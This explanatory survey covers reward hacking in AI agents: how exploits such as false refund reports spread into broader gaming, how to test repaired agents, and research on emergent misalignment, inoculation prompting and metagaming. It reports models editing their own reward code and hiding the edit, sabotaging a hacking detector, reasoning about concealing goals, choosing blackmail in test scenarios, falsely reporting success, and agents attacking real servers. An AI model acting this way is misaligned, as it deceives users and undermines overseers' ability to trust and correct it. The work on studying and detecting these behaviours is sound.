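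It is less clear whether an agent can report a habit it learned in training. The hidden objective in *Spilling the Beans* was part of the task, so the model had it in context. An agent that passes an invented parameter may be unable to report doing so, because nothing in its context marks the parameter as invented. Models also make up explanations, as o3 did, so the shop should check admissions against its logs. It should also be careful about penalizing agents for what they admit, because if an agent loses reward for admitting a false report but not for hiding one, training will favor hiding.

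### How a habit can outlive its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit through several models. After GPT-5.1's release, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. The words were especially common in responses to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere.

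OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without these words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had given higher scores to the outputs with the words in 76.2% of the datasets. This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, the words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce responses with and without the instructions, so reinforcing a word in one setting can make it more likely in others.

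OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet goblins and gremlins appeared in its outputs more often than in GPT-5.4's. The examples used for its supervised fine-tuning contained many of these words. OpenAI says developers can carry a habit forward when they use one model's outputs as training examples for the next. The later model then learns the habit by imitation, without any reward for it.

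Removing a reward also doesn't make a habit less likely, because the weights stay the same until other training changes them. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the creatures, and its post includes a command that runs Codex without that instruction. The instruction therefore hides the habit without removing it from the model.

The evidence for the reward's role is fairly good, because the comparison held the task constant. The role of the reused outputs is more of an inference, since OpenAI doesn't report training a copy of GPT-5.5 on filtered data.

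The words in this case scored well because the reward favored a style of writing, not because a simulated customer or tool behaved unrealistically, so this isn't a simulator exploit. But an exploit could be passed on in the same way. If a shop saves its highest-scoring simulated conversations to fine-tune its next agent, false refund reports will be among them, even if the shop has since repaired the simulator. These reports would also be harder to filter out than single words, though even those required some judgment from OpenAI, because most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. The sentence "Your refund is on its way" reads the same whether it is true or false, so the shop would have to check each use of it against the tool log.

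### Checking the repaired agent

A developer who has retrained the refund agent can test it on the original trigger, then on altered ones, then on real traffic.

1. Make the refund tool return the error that used to lead to false reports, in a few hundred conversations. Run the same conversations with the agent from before the repair, to confirm that the test still provokes the habit, and with the checkpoint from before simulator training.
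2. Change the trigger. Reword the error, return an empty result, let the call fail late in a long conversation, require a one-word answer, or break the exchange tool instead. Some of these should be complete tasks, because safety training can leave misbehavior in agentic work in place.
3. Replay recent real conversations with the new agent before release. Afterwards, compare a sample of its refund claims with payment records.

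Someone who had no part in writing the training cases should write at least some of the altered triggers. Similarly, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreak prompts, half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that hadn't supplied any training data.

At every stage, the developer should also count what the agent does in place of the old habit, because a new bad habit can replace it, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant. A repaired refund agent might stall, or report that a refund failed when it went through.

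The target may be the false-report rate of the checkpoint from before simulator training, rather than zero. Any false reports that remain once the agent returns to that rate need a separate remedy.

### How many clean turns are enough

Suppose the developer reads n real turns and finds no false report. If the habit occurs in a share p of turns, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

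(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

A thousand turns without a case of the behavior rule out only rates above about 300 per 100,000. Ruling out rates above 10 per 100,000 takes about 30,000 turns without a case. If one case appears in n turns, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so ruling out rates above 10 per 100,000 takes about 47,000 turns.

The formula assumes that the person or monitor reading the turns catches every case. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5, which read the chain of thought, found 84% of the deceptive responses in a validation set. With a monitor like that, the number of turns needed rises from 30,000 to about 36,000. Monitors also raise false alarms, so someone has to check each flag against the tool log before concluding that the count is zero.

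The formula also treats turns as independent, but turns from the same conversation tend to be alike, so sampling one turn per conversation is safer. The sample should cover several weeks, because a single week may not include a payment outage.

Staging the failure that triggers the habit requires reading far fewer conversations than sampling ordinary traffic. If the refund call fails in 300 staged conversations and the agent never reports falsely, the rate of false reports after a failure is at most about 1%. If real failures occur in 0.5% of conversations, that means at most 5 false reports per 100,000 conversations. Establishing the same bound from ordinary traffic would require reading 60,000 conversations. On a day when 10% of payment calls fail, the bound rises to 100 per 100,000. The calculation holds only if the staged failures resemble real ones, so the check on real traffic is still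 necessary. In a revision to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

A clean result also applies only to the version tested. Calculator hacking became rarer in GPT-5.2 and then tripled in GPT-5.4, so the tests for every new release should include the staged failures.

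## Testing whether the habit spreads into broader gaming

Refund tests can show that an agent has stopped making false refund reports, but simulator training may also have changed its behavior in unrelated work. The agent uses the same weights for every task, which is how mentions of goblins spread from OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality to conversations that didn't use it.

### Three widths of spread

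A habit can spread narrowly, with the agent using the same trick in new tasks, or more broadly, to other ways of gaming a score or to misconduct where there is no score to gain. Each kind of spread needs its own test. The examples in the table are for an agent that learned to report failed refunds as successful.

| Width of spread | What the agent might do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The same trick in new tasks | Claim to have run software tests after the test tool failed | Break tools the agent never practised with and count false reports |
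| Other ways of gaming a score | Edit the tests so that a faulty program passes | Set tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating |
| Misconduct with no score in view | Disable a system that monitors AI agents | Offer a chance to do harm that earns no reward |

The developer should run each test on the trained agent, on the checkpoint from just before simulator training, and on a copy trained for the same time in a repaired simulator. If the trained agent edits the tests in 12% of the impossible tasks, the earlier checkpoint in 3% and the copy in 5%, then training in general accounts for two percentage points of the increase and the simulator's flaw for the other seven. Reliably distinguishing 5% from 12% takes about 250 tasks per version.

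### From flattery to editing the reward

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic provided an early example in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It first earned rewards for agreeing with a user's political views, and later for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it a task it hadn't trained on that let it edit the code that calculated its own reward. It edited that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts.

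The researchers designed the series to lead from mild to serious gaming, so the result shows that such spread can happen but not how common it is. It was also rare enough that a tester who stopped after 500 attempts would have had an even chance of seeing no cases.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues skipped the gradual steps and fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless gaming in short tasks. In one kind of task, the prompt says that a program will score a thank-you note by counting phrases such as "grateful", and the model fills the note with them. The models went on to game scores in other tasks. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to scores. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads a model to misbehave in unrelated situations.

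The habit can also spread unevenly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. They then gave it unfamiliar programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. On another set, and on the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, it rose only slightly. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that the habit had spread widely or hardly at all, depending on the test.

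The researchers had first trained some copies of the model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gamed the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks less often than the model without this preparation, but automated monitors caught a smaller share of their programming cheats.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a small open environment for studying reward hacking, likewise reports that learned hacking carried over to unfamiliar domains.

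### Anthropic's experiment with real training environments

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of misconduct when there is no score to pursue. The researchers trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat. One hack exits the program with a success code before any test runs. Another returns an object that equals anything the test compares it with. A third rewrites the testing software's report.

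The researchers told the model about these hacks because it might have taken a long time to find them by trial and error. In one version of the experiment, they first trained it on synthetic documents describing the hacks. In another, they described the hacks in the system prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for passing tests, and it learned to hack. This training did not reward misconduct outside the coding tasks.

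The researchers used six tests of misconduct. In some, they asked the model questions, for example about its goals. In others, they placed it in fictional situations, such as one where it learned of a new monitoring system and could use blackmail to block it, or one where it could frame a colleague. Misconduct rose at about the point in training when the model learned to hack. When asked about its goals, the model reasoned about hiding them behind good behavior in about half of its responses.

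In a more realistic test, the model worked as a coding agent on the files of the research project itself. One of its tasks was to help build a detector for reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model safety training based on feedback about its answers to ordinary chat requests. The trained model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who retested it only with chat-like questions would have concluded that the training had worked.

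Preventing the model from hacking, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable each worked as a remedy. The last of these reduced misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model hacked in more than 99% of its training tasks.

### Why permission to hack may limit the spread

That last remedy is called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to use both. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When tested without the instruction, the new model answered in English but still often used capitals.

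Their explanation is that training changes a model less when the text is already likely. With the instruction, Spanish is already likely, so training changes little, whereas without it, training has to make the model more likely to write Spanish in general. The same could apply to a false refund report. If nothing in the instructions calls for a false report, one way training can make it more likely is by making the model less honest in general. If the instructions say that only the message to the customer counts, a false report is already likely, so training has less to change.

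Some of their other experiments support this account. In tests with insecure code, instructions that described the unwanted behavior worked, while a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention it did not. An instruction whose meaning depended on a made-up fact worked only after the researchers taught the model that fact. But Tan and colleagues call for a more complete explanation, and they found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misconduct after inoculation.

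Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on reward hacking itself in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small model on programs that simply returned the expected answer for one visible test. When the training instructions asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later wrote correct programs more often and hacked less than a model trained without that request.

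Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that brings out the unwanted behavior most strongly. In four of the five cases they examined, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the instruction worked in training, at 0.57 to 0.90. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective.

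Wichers and colleagues used inoculation to make the hack itself rarer when nobody asks for it, whereas in Anthropic's experiment its main benefit was to reduce the misconduct elsewhere that hacking in training led to. Inoculation could therefore limit how far a refund agent's habit spreads without stopping its false refund reports.

### Misconduct that ordinary tests miss

A remedy can also make the spread harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The paper then repeated the questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as Python text, which resembled the insecure-code examples. With this prompt, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned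 even when insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture.

Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the code.

Prompts with the same form as the inoculation instruction could also set off misconduct in inoculated models, even if the prompts were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller, but did not disappear, when the model trained on its own outputs or when the examples included reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds that prompts are most likely to bring back a suppressed behavior when they put the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training. Similar wording was a weaker predictor. That evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

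A tester should therefore run each scenario twice, once in neutral form and once with features of the simulator. For the refund agent, these could include the shop's system prompt, the format of its order numbers and the layout of its tool responses, but the scenario should remain unrelated to refunds. If the agent misbehaves only in the second version, the habit has spread but depends partly on the appearance of the training environment. Real customers' conversations may look similar, since developers usually build a simulator to resemble the service.

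### Replications and objections

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the core of Anthropic's experiment with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using a system prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. As a control, they trained other copies with the loopholes closed. They measured misconduct by averaging ten scores, most from conversations in which another model probed for bad behavior.

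Only the runs that learned to hack became more misaligned. Adding the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" kept misconduct close to the level of models that hadn't learned to hack. Each version had five runs, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the results.

They also tried to change the model's attitude before it learned to hack, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described hacking more favorably, but learning to hack made it more misaligned than the models that had received only hints. Misconduct scores for individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 with hints alone. A model's stated views about a habit are therefore a poor guide to how far the habit will spread.

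Other replications have had less clear results. Jose and Stastny cite one that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In some informally published experiments from 2026, open models learned to hack reliably, but their misconduct was inconsistent when there was no score. Models that had discovered their own hacks in a varied set of coding environments showed almost no such misconduct, although they cheated in some new tasks.

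These null results strengthen a common objection to Anthropic's experiment, that the researchers had taught the model about the hacks. The documents or hints may have led the model to associate these actions with cheating, and cheating with other bad behavior. OpenAI's calculator hacking suggests that a model can learn to hack without such help, but it is less certain that hacking learned this way leads to misconduct elsewhere. The models, environments and training methods also differed between the experiments, so the absence of hints may not explain the null results.

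A second objection is that some of the evidence comes from small models or from fine-tuning on written examples. This is a fair criticism of *School of Reward Hacks*, both papers that introduced inoculation prompting, and Dubiński and colleagues' tests. Training a model to copy someone else's bad answers may change it differently from reinforcing its own. The objection applies less to Anthropic's experiment and the one with Llama, which used reinforcement learning. But Jose and Stastny trained one model in one environment, and Anthropic's environments and model are private.

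Models may also recognize that they are being tested, as OpenAI found with most conventional tests. A model that recognizes a contrived blackmail scenario may behave better than it would in real use, or it may behave worse because it treats the scenario as fiction. Comparing it with a copy trained in a repaired environment helps, because both copies face the same scenario, but the comparison can still mislead if training has made one copy better at recognizing tests. The sabotage of Anthropic's own research code is also harder to dismiss as role-play.

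### Reasoning about the grader

Reinforcement learning can change how much a model reasons about tests and grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this for Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They looked for metagaming, or reasoning about grading and oversight, in the chain of thought of o3 checkpoints from a part of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. OpenAI's deployment researchers also counted this kind of reasoning.

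Metagaming became more common during training, both in safety tests and in difficult engineering tasks. The share of safety tests in which the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no such tests. The model also searched its files more often for a grader it assumed was there. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because in one scenario metagaming rose while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

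The safety training that followed had mixed effects. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% by the time OpenAI released the model. In a scenario where the model had an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have started acting well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader. In a third scenario, where a high score would prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

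Metagaming was rare in real use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT turns and in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model had identified its setting as deployment.

This isn't evidence that an exploit had spread. Successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout the training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined, and the model showed no misconduct on two sets of questions from Anthropic's experiment. Reasoning about a grader can also be harmless, as when a coding assistant considers what the hidden tests might cover. But an agent that reasons about its grader may be better at finding new ways to satisfy it, including ways its training never rewarded.

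In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the real servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

A developer can track metagaming by searching the agent's reasoning at successive checkpoints. The search should include unusual words, because o3 began using terms like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever was judging it. Penalizing such reasoning is risky because the agent might learn to leave it out but still act on it.

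### Applying the tests to simulated users and tools

These experiments concern exploits of graders and coding environments. None trained an agent on a flawed simulated customer or a lenient mock service and then looked for wider misconduct. The claim that false refund reports or sales pressure would spread in the same way is therefore an inference.

The closest evidence from simulated users comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues, whose assistant manipulated gameable users, but public tests of flattery and toxic language didn't detect this. This suggests that the habit's spread was limited, although those tests may have lacked the cues that triggered the behavior.

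How far the habit spreads may also depend on the kind of exploit. A false refund report is a lie, and models' training text associates lying with other misconduct. Inventing a parameter has no such association, and an agent may have no way of knowing that the parameter is wrong. If emergent misalignment depends on these associations, false reports should spread more widely than invented parameters. Sales pressure could fall in between, because some people regard it as ordinary persuasion.

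A developer could test this prediction by training copies of the same model in simulators that each reward one exploit, along with a control copy in a simulator that rewards none. The developer would then give every copy the same unfamiliar broken tools, impossible coding tasks and opportunities for misconduct, both with and without the simulator's formatting. Each simulator would need several training runs.

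Another copy could train on false refund reports with an instruction that only the message to the customer counts in this exercise. If this copy learns to make false reports as often as the copy trained without an instruction, but misbehaves less in unrelated tasks, inoculation has limited the spread. Training a further copy with an irrelevant instruction of similar length would show whether the instruction's content made the difference.
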